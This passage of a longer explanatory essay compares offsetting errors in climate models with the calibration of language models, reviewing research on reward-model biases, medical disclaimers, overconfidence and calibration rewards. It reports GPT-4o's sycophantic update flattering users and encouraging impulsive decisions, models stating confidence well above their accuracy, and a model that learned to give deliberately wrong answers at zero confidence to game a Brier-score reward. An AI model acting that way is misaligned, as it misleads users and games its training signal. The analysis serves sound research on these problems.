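The new law on credit ratings coincided with a recession and new rules for investors, so nobody can be sure which of them changed the ratings. Climate models are a cleaner comparison. Some match past temperatures because their errors cancel, but there is no commercial motive behind the errors, and a modeller can change one condition in a simulation while leaving the rest alone.

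A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. Greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide warm the planet. Aerosols, fine particles in the air, cool it overall, partly by reflecting sunlight and partly by making clouds more reflective. Both influences grew during much of the twentieth century, so a model that exaggerates both can still get the temperature right.

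### Two ways to match the same century

Climate scientists call a change in the planet's energy balance a forcing, and measure it in watts per square metre ("watts" for short below). A model's climate sensitivity is how much it warms in response to a given forcing. Ignoring the time the oceans take to warm up, the relation is roughly

$$\Delta T = s\,(G - A)$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $s$ the sensitivity, $G$ the forcing from greenhouse gases and $A$ the cooling effect of aerosols.

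Suppose greenhouse gases have added 2 watts of heating. A model with a sensitivity of 1 °C per watt and 1.2 watts of aerosol cooling warms by 1 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.8 °C. A model with half the sensitivity and only 0.4 watts of aerosol cooling also warms by 0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.8 °C. If the real planet has warmed by 0.8 °C too, we can't tell from the average temperature which model is closer to the truth.

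The truth might lie halfway between the two models, with greenhouse gases adding 1.5 °C and aerosols removing 0.7 °C. The strong model then overstates both effects by 0.5 °C, and the weak model understates both by the same amount. The table shows total warming under different conditions.

| Conditions | Strong model | Real climate (assumed) | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
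| Greenhouse forcing and aerosols both double | 1.6 °C | 1.6 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Greenhouse forcing doubles, aerosols stay level | 2.8 °C | 2.3 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Greenhouse forcing doubles, aerosols halve | 3.4 °C | 2.65 °C | 1.9 °C |

The models agree as long as greenhouse gases and aerosols grow in proportion. But in most scenarios for this century, aerosols fall while greenhouse gases keep rising. The strong model then loses much of the exaggerated cooling that had offset its exaggerated warming, so its projection is 0.75 °C too high. The weak model's projection is too low by the same amount.

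*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) documents this pattern in real models. Total human-caused forcing in their simulations of the twentieth century differed by a factor of two, and the models with less forcing tended to have higher sensitivity. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold. The strong and weak models above differ by the same factors.

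Such a match can lead to circular reasoning. If modellers choose the strength of the aerosol effect to make their model fit the temperature record, they can't then cite the fit as evidence for that strength.

### Clouds in newer models

Research centres around the world run the same set of experiments on their models so that anyone can compare the results. In the sixth round, CMIP6, both of the offsetting effects involve clouds. The first is cloud feedback, in which clouds change as the planet warms and can amplify or dampen the warming. The second is the direct effect of aerosols on clouds. Water condenses on the particles, which can make the clouds brighter.

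Among 30 CMIP6 models, the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranges from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Differences in cloud feedback statistically account for 69% of that variation. Models whose clouds amplify warming more also tend to have stronger cooling from aerosols' effect on clouds, and the two effects share 60% of their variation. This share is 83% among the 15 models that best reproduce the warming since the late nineteenth century, but only 17% among the other 15. We would expect this pattern if models with strong cloud feedback need strong aerosol cooling to match the observed warming.

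The errors offset each other much less well within each hemisphere, because most human aerosols are in the Northern Hemisphere. The nine models with the strongest cloud feedback have almost the same global average temperature over the twentieth century as the nine with the weakest. But the strong-feedback models warm the Northern Hemisphere too little compared with the Southern, most clearly between 1950 and 2000, and the weak-feedback models match the observed difference better. This is evidence that the most sensitive models combine too much warming with too much cooling. Comparing hemispheres is like drawing separate reliability diagrams for medical and travel questions, so it would not expose an offset like model C's.

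### How tuning and selection produce an offset

Clouds are too small for a climate model's grid, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. These formulas have adjustable parameters, which modellers tune by trial and error to reduce the model's errors (Saravanan 2021, *Tuning Climate*). Saravanan compares tuning to the repairs on the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which often had unexpected effects that needed further repairs. Tuning reduces errors in simulations of the present and past, but it can't guarantee accurate predictions.

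Modellers quoted in Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk* (2014) say that when tuning improves a model, they usually expect the reason to be "compensation among model errors" rather than parameters reaching their true values.

Climate scientists disagree about how far they tune models to past warming. A 2016 article in *Science* claimed that modellers had calibrated nearly every model "precisely" to twentieth-century records. Gavin (2016) disputes this in *Tuning in to climate models*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. He argues that the previous generation of models simulated between 0.25 and 1.17 °C of warming over the century, too wide a range for precise tuning. He also cites a survey in which almost all modelling groups tuned the balance between the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere, but about half did not tune to trends over time. Groups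 that do not tune to trends can use them as an independent test.

However, an offset can arise without precise tuning. A modeller who commented on the post recalled that groups in Japan at most threw out a model whose match was embarrassingly bad. Suppose a group builds four models, combining the high and low sensitivities above with the large and small aerosol effects. High sensitivity with a large aerosol effect gives 0.8 °C of warming, as does low sensitivity with a small one. High sensitivity with a small aerosol effect gives 1.6 °C, and low sensitivity with a large one gives 0.4 °C. If the group discards the last two without adjusting anything, both remaining models match the record, and the more sensitive one has the larger aerosol effect.

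The same could happen to a chatbot. A developer who builds many versions and releases only those with good reliability diagrams may be selecting versions whose biases happen to cancel. The offset would then be less of a coincidence than it seems, but the selection only ensures that the biases cancel under test conditions.

The offset may also have a physical cause. In two climate models, faster conversion of cloud droplets into rain goes with stronger cooling from aerosols. It also makes clouds outside the tropics thicken less as the planet warms, so they counteract less of the warming. One setting can therefore strengthen both the aerosol cooling and the warming that offsets it. Cleaner air would still upset the balance, because the cooling depends on the amount of aerosol and the cloud feedback depends on temperature.

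### Different settings with similar scores

Even a single model can match the present climate in several ways. In *Addressing discrepancy in the calibration of a climate model*, Peatier, Sanderson and Terray ran 102 versions of ARPEGE-Climat, the atmospheric part of a French climate model, and varied 30 parameters at once. Each run covered 1979 to 1981. They used the results to build a statistical formula that predicts the errors of settings they hadn't run.

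They then looked for settings that should perform better overall than the version experts had already tuned. In symbols, a setting $\theta$ passed if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p_j(\theta)}{p_j(\theta_0)} < 1$$

Here $p_j$ is the part of the squared error in climate variable $j$ that depends on the parameters, $\theta_0$ is the experts' setting, and $n$ is the number of variables, which was five in their main application. Because the score is an average, a setting can be worse on some variables and still pass. With two variables, a setting with 40% less error on one and 30% more on the other would score (0.6 + 1.3)/2 = 0.95.

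Peatier and colleagues sorted the settings that passed into 12 groups by their pattern of error and tested one from each group in the full model. They conclude that settings with different trade-offs can perform about equally well and could lead to significantly different future climates. Three simulated years are too few to show how much those climates would differ, so the difference remains a possibility.

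Some of the error doesn't depend on the parameters, because it comes from processes the model leaves out or represents badly. Tuning can mask such an error with an offsetting one but can't remove it, so publishing only one tuned version understates the uncertainty. Gavin supports a proposal by the statistician Daniel Williamson that research centres submit several versions of each model, tuned in different ways.

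### Do biases stay the same in a warmer climate?

If a model's biases stayed constant, scientists could measure them today and subtract them from its projections, as the caterer did with the rain forecasts. Scientists can't yet compare projections with observations of the future climate, so Krinner and Flanner (2018), in *Striking stationarity of large-scale climate model bias patterns under strong climate change*, tested whether biases stay constant by comparing models with one another.

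Krinner and Flanner defined each model's bias as its difference from the average of all the models. Krinner, Codron and colleagues (2020) justify this choice in *Corrections de biais dans et/ou pour des projections régionales avec LMDZ* on the grounds that the average does better than any single model at the global scale. Krinner and Flanner mapped each model's biases in temperature, rainfall, pressure and wind under pre-industrial conditions, and again after a sudden fourfold increase in carbon dioxide. They then tried to match each high-carbon-dioxide map to its model, using only its correlation with the pre-industrial maps. They were right in almost all cases, which would be extremely unlikely if the patterns didn't persist. They think this opens the way to correcting biases in projections of a changed climate.

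The result is good evidence that the geographical pattern of a model's errors persists, but correlation is a poor measure of their size. If a model is too warm by 1, 2 and 3 °C in three regions and later by 2, 4 and 6 °C, the two patterns are perfectly correlated even though every error has doubled.

Comparing models with their average also hides any error they all share. *Over-projected Pacific warming and extreme El Niño frequency* identifies 13 biases, common to the previous generation of models, that together distort their projections of the Pacific. The paper's correction grows in proportion to global warming, so it treats the distortion as predictable but not constant.

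The main experiment also changed only carbon dioxide, so it couldn't test an offset between greenhouse gases and aerosols. Krinner and Flanner found similar persistence between two historical periods, but the climate changed much less between them.

Krinner and colleagues tested bias correction more directly. They treated one climate model as the real world and corrected another centre's atmospheric model to match its present-day climate. They then ran the corrected and uncorrected versions to 2100 under very strong warming and compared both with the first model's projection. Across three pairs of models, the corrections reduced errors in temperature, wind and pressure by 40–60%, and they kept about 80% of their benefit until global warming exceeded 3 °C.

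After 2080, one corrected model, ARPEGE, had larger errors in surface pressure than its uncorrected version. The stand-in world for ARPEGE began with high air pressure over the Southern Ocean, which then fell sharply, and the corrected model matched the starting pressure but not the fall. Krinner and colleagues also warn that a fixed correction can override a real shift in a feature such as a narrow band of wind if the correction is about as large as the wind itself. They didn't see this in their own simulations, where the corrections were only about as large as the projected changes.

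Biases have changed over much shorter periods in seasonal forecasting. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* compares model biases in a training period with those in a later test period. Most of the biases became warmer. The change was relatively large in four models, whose forecasts warmed between the two periods while observed temperatures fell. A correction based only on the training period would have left those forecasts too warm.

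Correcting large-scale patterns under moderate warming therefore has reasonable support. But this kind of correction can't fix the strong and weak models in the example, because both match today's global temperature exactly and so have no measured bias to subtract. Their errors appear only when the balance between greenhouse gases and aerosols changes.

### When an offset survives

Call the upward error $u$ and the downward error $d$, and let both depend on conditions $z$. If they cancel under the present conditions, they will still cancel under new conditions $z'$ only if both change by the same amount:

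$$u(z') - u(z) = d(z') - d(z)$$

In the strong model, both errors are 0.5 °C today. If greenhouse forcing and aerosols both double, each error grows to 1 °C and the two still cancel. If greenhouse forcing doubles while aerosols halve, the upward error still grows to 1 °C but the downward one shrinks to 0.25 °C.

An offset is safest when both errors depend on the same conditions in the same way. If one formula in a model overstates the warming from carbon dioxide by 0.1 °C per watt and another understates it by the same amount, the errors cancel at any level of carbon dioxide. When the errors depend on different conditions, as with greenhouse gases and aerosols, the offset lasts only while those conditions change together.

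A long record is weak evidence that errors will keep offsetting each other if the conditions behind them changed together throughout it. Periods when those conditions diverged are more useful. Emissions of sulphur dioxide, a major source of aerosols, were almost level after 1980 while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising, so the years since then are a better test of the offset than the decades before.

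For model C, this means asking whether both commercial pressures respond in the same way to the same things, such as the stakes of a question.

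## Engagement and liability pressures on language models

Two commercial pressures cancel as they do in model C only if both exist and are equal on every question. The evidence for each pressure is uneven. Researchers can measure which answers a reward favours and how a model's confidence changes during training, but they can rarely see why a company chose that reward. So even when a change in behaviour is well measured, attributing it to a wish to please customers or avoid lawsuits is usually an inference.

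### How raters' preferences can raise confidence

People can't judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

If raters compare "The answer is 1912" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1912" and choose the direct version 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score direct wording slightly higher. Training keeps favouring whichever version scores higher, so the chatbot may end up using direct wording on nearly every question, including those where there is good reason to doubt the answer. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

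Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for this preference in five openly available reward models. They added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. A sensible reward model $r$ would rank the four possible versions like this:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

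None of the five reward models did so reliably. When shown the same wrong answer with and without a hedge, all of them tended to prefer the version without. When only the right answer had a hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. In a related test, Fein and colleagues labelled right answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and recorded which label each reward model preferred. The correlation between this preference and whether the reward model could pick out the right answer without labels was 0.35 for the best reward model and almost zero for the worst, so a preference for high confidence was a poor indicator of whether the reward model could identify the right answer.

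The researchers reduced the bias by finding the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers and subtracting it. Afterwards, the reward models still preferred direct wording on questions they got right, but preferred hedged wording on questions they got wrong. In one reward model, subtracting the patterns linked to the confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much reduced it to about 0.01.

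They also found that developers had overcorrected a different bias. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised long answers even when those answers were correct. Developers who try to correct a known bias can therefore correct it by the wrong amount.

Fein and colleagues measured what the reward models favour but didn't use them to train chatbots, so their results don't show how much more confident a chatbot would become. Companies keep the reward models behind their products private, and those may have different biases.

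### Before and after post-training

Comparing models before and after post-training comes closer to measuring the effect on confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, measuring confidence by the probabilities each model gave to the answer options. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 before post-training to 0.22 after post-training with the normal chat format, while accuracy improved. Post-training also worsened calibration when the models had to state their confidence as a percentage.

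They then showed the models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher for answers presented as their own. The evidence for an answer doesn't depend on who gave it, so in at least this respect the models' confidence didn't track the evidence. But the difference has no obvious commercial cause. A model may have learned it from examples in which assistants stand by what they have said.

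Post-training combines imitation of written examples, rewards based on preferences, and other steps, so comparing a model before and after all of them can't show how much of the damage to calibration came from raters who like confident answers.

### Overconfidence without anyone to please

Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raters' tastes don't affect this reward, but the model's confidence still rises. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy did not rise as fast, and a version of the ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

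If the evidence gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, a model that picks each with those probabilities is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always picks the likelier answer is right 70% of the time, so a reward for correct answers favours it. An observer who measured confidence by consistency would put that model's confidence at 100%. The reward also doesn't depend on any stated confidence, so adding "99% sure" to a wrong answer doesn't reduce it.

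This makes overconfidence poor evidence of engagement pressure. A company that cared only about accurate mathematics answers, and never asked customers what they liked, could still produce an overconfident model.

### OpenAI's change to its user-feedback signal

The best-documented case of engagement pressure on a commercial chatbot concerns sycophancy, the researchers' term for flattery and agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account.

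OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

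The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

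OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and none of the standard tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial.

This is a real example of one reward restraining another until OpenAI changed the balance. However, OpenAI reported no measurements of stated confidence, so the episode doesn't show that the thumbs-up signal made the model more confident. Agreeing with users can even lower confidence, for instance when a user doubts a correct answer. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Its account supports the claim that a signal of what users like can change a model's behaviour quickly, but is weaker evidence of how much of the change came from that signal.

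### A legal reason to add warnings

The legal incentive to be cautious may have little effect on stated confidence. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), describes a case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation.

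The court held that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because he had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also considered those warnings when it found that OpenAI had not acted with malice. Goldman points out that the case was weak for other reasons, including Walters's admission that he had suffered no actual damages, so it offers limited guidance for later cases.

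The warnings that helped OpenAI were general. They didn't give the journalist a probability, such as 40%, that this particular summary was wrong. If courts count general warnings in a company's favor, the company can protect itself by adding them without changing its model's stated confidence.

### The decline in medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models say that they aren't doctors. They collected 500 medical questions like those people type into search engines, 100 on each of five topics. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onwards each question three times. They did the same with 1,500 medical images.

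They counted a disclaimer only if the model said explicitly that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count.

On the text questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a disclaimer. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. A single model may not represent 2022's chatbots in general, but the averages also fell from 2023 to 2025.

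The result for images is less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But by their own figures, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images in 2025, and a simple average of the four models from that year is about 10%.

Liability concerns make it hard to explain which topics get disclaimers. A wrong answer about combining two drugs could easily harm someone, so a company worried about lawsuits should want a disclaimer there. But GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 0.3% of its answers about medication safety, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies' policies may focus on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimate the legal risk of clinical errors.

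They also suggest that models may leave out disclaimers because they favour fluent conversation and user engagement. They couldn't test this, since companies don't publish how their models' safety features work. Their data also fit another explanation, that developers thought better models needed fewer warnings. Across the image models, those with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models were more accurate, so anything else that changed over those years could have produced the same correlation.

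### Caution that a count of disclaimers misses

A model can stop including the disclaimer that it isn't a doctor and still refer people to doctors. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. They ran the test in July 2025, only a few months after Sharma and colleagues ran theirs. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional.

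Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% clearly advised seeing a professional, sometimes urgently. The two teams used different questions, and Reis and colleagues classified the answers with GPT-4o, which agreed only moderately with doctors on Grok 3's answers. Even so, their different definitions of caution probably explain much of the gap.

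All four models gave stronger advice when the case was more urgent. A model trained to avoid lawsuits might do that, but so would one simply giving good medical advice, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other studies found that disclaimers were common even under narrower definitions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. For chest X-rays, however, Sharma and colleagues found rates of only 1–2% in OpenAI's models by late 2024. The format of a question can matter as much as its subject. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to a text question and in none of their answers about images. The study used only five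 image questions, so the zero rate is an imprecise estimate.

A model can add or drop a disclaimer without changing its stated confidence, so the fall in disclaimers doesn't show that stated confidence rose. The disclaimers that remain don't show that liability pressure lowers stated confidence either. A model may hedge because the evidence is weak, because its developer trained it to be honest about doubt, or because it learned from medical websites that hedge.

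### Underconfident models in 2026

If liability pressure lowered stated confidence enough to matter, some models should be underconfident, and a few reports describe this. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing and say how sure they were. Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was far too confident, stating 43% confidence on average when it was right 5% of the time.

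The test records the error but doesn't show its cause. Anthropic may have trained its models to be cautious about naming people, or to be cautious in general. The Claude models may also have contained more knowledge than they could detect.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

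Schwarz thinks the agent "chickened out" of its own conclusion. He suggests training against overconfidence could be responsible, or the caution might be a deliberate safety feature. The forecast does look too low, but the agent's estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so some doubt was reasonable. The example also comes from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Some events that a calibrated forecaster calls unlikely will still happen, and anyone who reads only those forecasts will think her too cautious.

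Reports of overconfidence are more common, and some concern the strongest models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its stated chances averaged 61.7%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. Selection widens the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve will tend to pick those where its estimates are too high, but this is very unlikely to explain all of a 51-point gap.

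*Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model tested was overconfident before starting computer tasks carried out through text commands, by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 to 41 on a harder set. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, found that they had stated at least 80% confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers on questions where the relevant evidence was hard to find. That count alone doesn't prove overconfidence, since a calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence will still get about 100 wrong. But the audit also found that answers given at 90–100% confidence were right far less often than the stated confidence implied.

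Most of these models have a positive total error in the formula from the numerical comparison. This is compatible with a strong upward push and a weaker downward one, but equally compatible with no liability pressure, or with models that misjudge hard problems.

### Experiments with tilted rewards

Outsiders can't adjust a company's incentives, so the clearest evidence that incentives affect calibration comes from researchers who set the rewards themselves. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models under rewards that ranged from lenient to harsh on overconfidence.

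Each reward consists of two functions. A model that states confidence $c$ receives $f(c)$ if its answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. When the answer's actual chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$E(c, p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

A proper scoring reward makes the expected reward $E$ highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ of being right, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. One example gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score, so the reward is $f(c) = 1 - (1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $g(c) = -c^2$ for a wrong one. A model that misstates its confidence then loses $(c-p)^2$ on average, so it loses as much by overstating its confidence by ten percentage points as by understating it by ten.

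Other proper rewards are lopsided. An honest report still scores best, but a small error in one direction lowers the score more than the same error in the other. The table shows five of the study's rewards applied to an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Reward | Expected loss from stating 70% | Expected loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted toward overconfidence ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |
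| Brier score plus correctness | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Tilted toward underconfidence ("Underconfidence-4") | 0.0162 | 0.0219 |
| Strongly tilted toward underconfidence ("Brier-log Hybrid") | 0.0189 | 0.0386 |

Tan and colleagues trained three models with roughly two to four billion parameters on mathematics and reading questions. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. Overconfidence generally shrank as the penalty for it increased. The main exception was one model on one set of mathematics problems, where many answers in the wrong format distorted the results.

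A perfect learner would have reported the same honest confidence under all the proper rewards. The results differed because training is imperfect and leaves some errors in place. When a lopsided reward penalizes some errors lightly, training does less to correct those errors. A developer can therefore shift a model's calibration even while honesty remains the best strategy.

In the mathematics results that Tan and colleagues plot in detail, the reward tilted most strongly toward underconfidence produced a well-calibrated model. The plain Brier reward, which has no tilt, also produced good calibration, so there is no need to assume that the tilt worked by cancelling the overconfidence models usually start with.

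These rewards resemble commercial pressure in structure, but the experiment involved no customers or lawyers, and every answer was either right or wrong. The results make it plausible that a company's incentives could push calibration either way, but they don't show that any company's incentives have done so.

### A calibrated model that answers wrongly on purpose

Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence can fail badly if the reward leaves out accuracy. When Tan and colleagues used only the Brier score as the reward, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model learned to give wrong answers with 0% confidence, the safest way to earn a perfect score. It was almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because nearly all its answers were wrong.

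A milder version of the problem appears if the reward weights the Brier penalty twice as heavily as correctness. A model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p - 2p(1-p)$, or $p(2p-1)$. For a question it has a 40% chance of getting right, the expected reward is −0.08, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. In one set of reading questions, accuracy fell from 63% under the correctness-only reward to 53% under this one on the easy questions, and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones.

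Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this. Such a reward must make honesty the best strategy, and its average value must never fall as the chance of being right rises. The version that counts the Brier penalty once meets both conditions. In most of the tests, models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone.

### Learning to use low confidence

Wang and colleagues found that, even with a well-designed reward, training barely affects confidence levels that rarely appear in a model's answers. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had stated confidence below 50% before this training.

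Wang and colleagues dealt with this by adding an earlier stage that shows the model examples at every level. They had it answer each question 50 times, then gave each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solved a question 60% of the time, its right answers got a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. These average 60% over all its attempts, so the targets don't push confidence up or down overall. This stage improved calibration and the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones under all five training methods they tried.

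Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. They therefore rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence in each response separately. On mathematics problems, this lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 while keeping the accuracy gained from ordinary training.

### Proper scoring compared with balancing two biases

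A proper scoring reward might seem to be the opposite of two biased rewards in balance. But the Brier score is itself a balance of this kind. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$-(c - z)^2 = 2cz - c^2 - z^2$$

The first term adds $2c$ to a model's score when the model is right, and by itself would push confidence up to 100%. The second subtracts $c^2$ every time, and by itself would push confidence down to zero. The third doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Together, the first two have an expected value of $2pc - c^2$, which is highest at $c = p$, so the two pressures balance at 70% when the evidence supports 70%, and at 90% when it supports 90%.

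Most pairs of biased rewards don't have this property. Suppose engagement pressure pays a model $0.32c$ for every answer, right or wrong, and liability pressure charges it $c^2$ for each wrong answer. The expected reward is $0.32c - (1-p)c^2$, which is highest at

$$c = \frac{0.16}{1-p}$$

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 80%. A developer who tested only such questions would see perfect calibration. But the same reward favours 53% when the evidence supports 70%, and 100% when it supports 90%. On the 2,000-question test, the model would be 17 points too low on everyday questions and ten points too high on medical and legal ones.

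So an offset that works on every answer, like model C's, needs something that ties confidence to the evidence as well as two equal pressures. A proper scoring reward can supply it. Suppose a developer uses the Brier score, engagement pressure adds $2uc$ to the reward, and liability pressure subtracts $2dc$. The expected reward is then highest at

$$c = p + u - d$$

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With $u$ and $d$ both at 0.10, the best strategy is to state exactly what the evidence supports, as model C does. If $d$ falls to 0.04, every answer becomes six points too confident.

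A developer can limit that damage by giving more weight to a proper reward such as the Brier score, without balancing the biased rewards. If the Brier score has five times the weight, the same imbalance moves stated confidence by only 1.2 points. Changes in commercial pressure then have little effect on calibration, whereas a developer who relies on balancing biased rewards must readjust them each time the pressure changes.

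### Whether the two pressures would stay in balance

Nothing in this evidence suggests that engagement and liability pressures would be equal on their own. Most of the recent tests found overconfidence, and on the author-identification task, models from different developers erred in opposite directions. The reward models that came to penalise long answers also show how easily a developer can overshoot. If a company's two pressures did match, it would most likely be because someone had measured calibration on a set of test questions and adjusted the training until the results on those questions looked right.

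The two pressures are also unlikely to affect the same questions to the same degree. The reward models' preference for direct wording appeared in general knowledge and mathematics, where lawsuits are unlikely. Legal caution should be strongest in areas such as medicine, although the medical studies found that even there it varies with the topic, the urgency of the case and whether the question includes an image. If the pressures cancel at all, they are therefore more likely to cancel across questions, as in model B, than within each answer. Results broken down by subject can test for cancellation across questions, but testing for it within answers would require examining signals inside the model.

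The balance would probably not last long either. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it changed the model's behaviour over one weekend by rewriting its instructions. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 11.7% of the May 2024 version's answers about mammograms, 1.7% of the August version's and none of the November version's. A hospital that tested GPT-4o's caution in May would have been using a noticeably different model with the same name by the end of the summer.

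## Language models whose errors cancel across subjects

A model like B looks calibrated only when its answers are pooled across subjects, so anyone with enough answers can test for offsetting errors by checking each subject separately. Researchers have done this with real language models and found opposite errors that partly cancel. But the most detailed evidence comes from models that never had commercial post-training, so the cancelling in those models must have another cause.

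### Calibrated on the whole exam

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tested LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They took the probability the model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. The model looked well calibrated on the exam as a whole, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in most individual subjects than in all subjects combined. In an illustration with five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02 and every subject's own ECE was higher. Virology was the worst, with an ECE 250% higher, or about 0.07. Li and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others.

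Some of this gap would appear even if the model were perfectly calibrated in every subject. If such a model answered 100 questions, spread evenly over ten confidence bins, chance alone would give it a measured ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 questions, the figure would fall to about 0.01. A single subject will therefore usually have a higher measured ECE than the whole exam. ECE also uses only the size of each error, so a list of ECEs by subject can't show whether the errors go in opposite directions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their subject curves jagged, but they report the same pattern on XNLI, a larger test. It measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and covers ten genres in 15 languages.

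The usual repair for miscalibration can make this problem worse. Li and colleagues also tested PaLM2-Large, a Google model, on new mixtures of MMLU subjects. Its average ECE was 0.063 uncorrected and 0.082 after they corrected its confidence with a single curve fitted to all the subjects together. A pooled curve would not change model B's confidence, since 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right.

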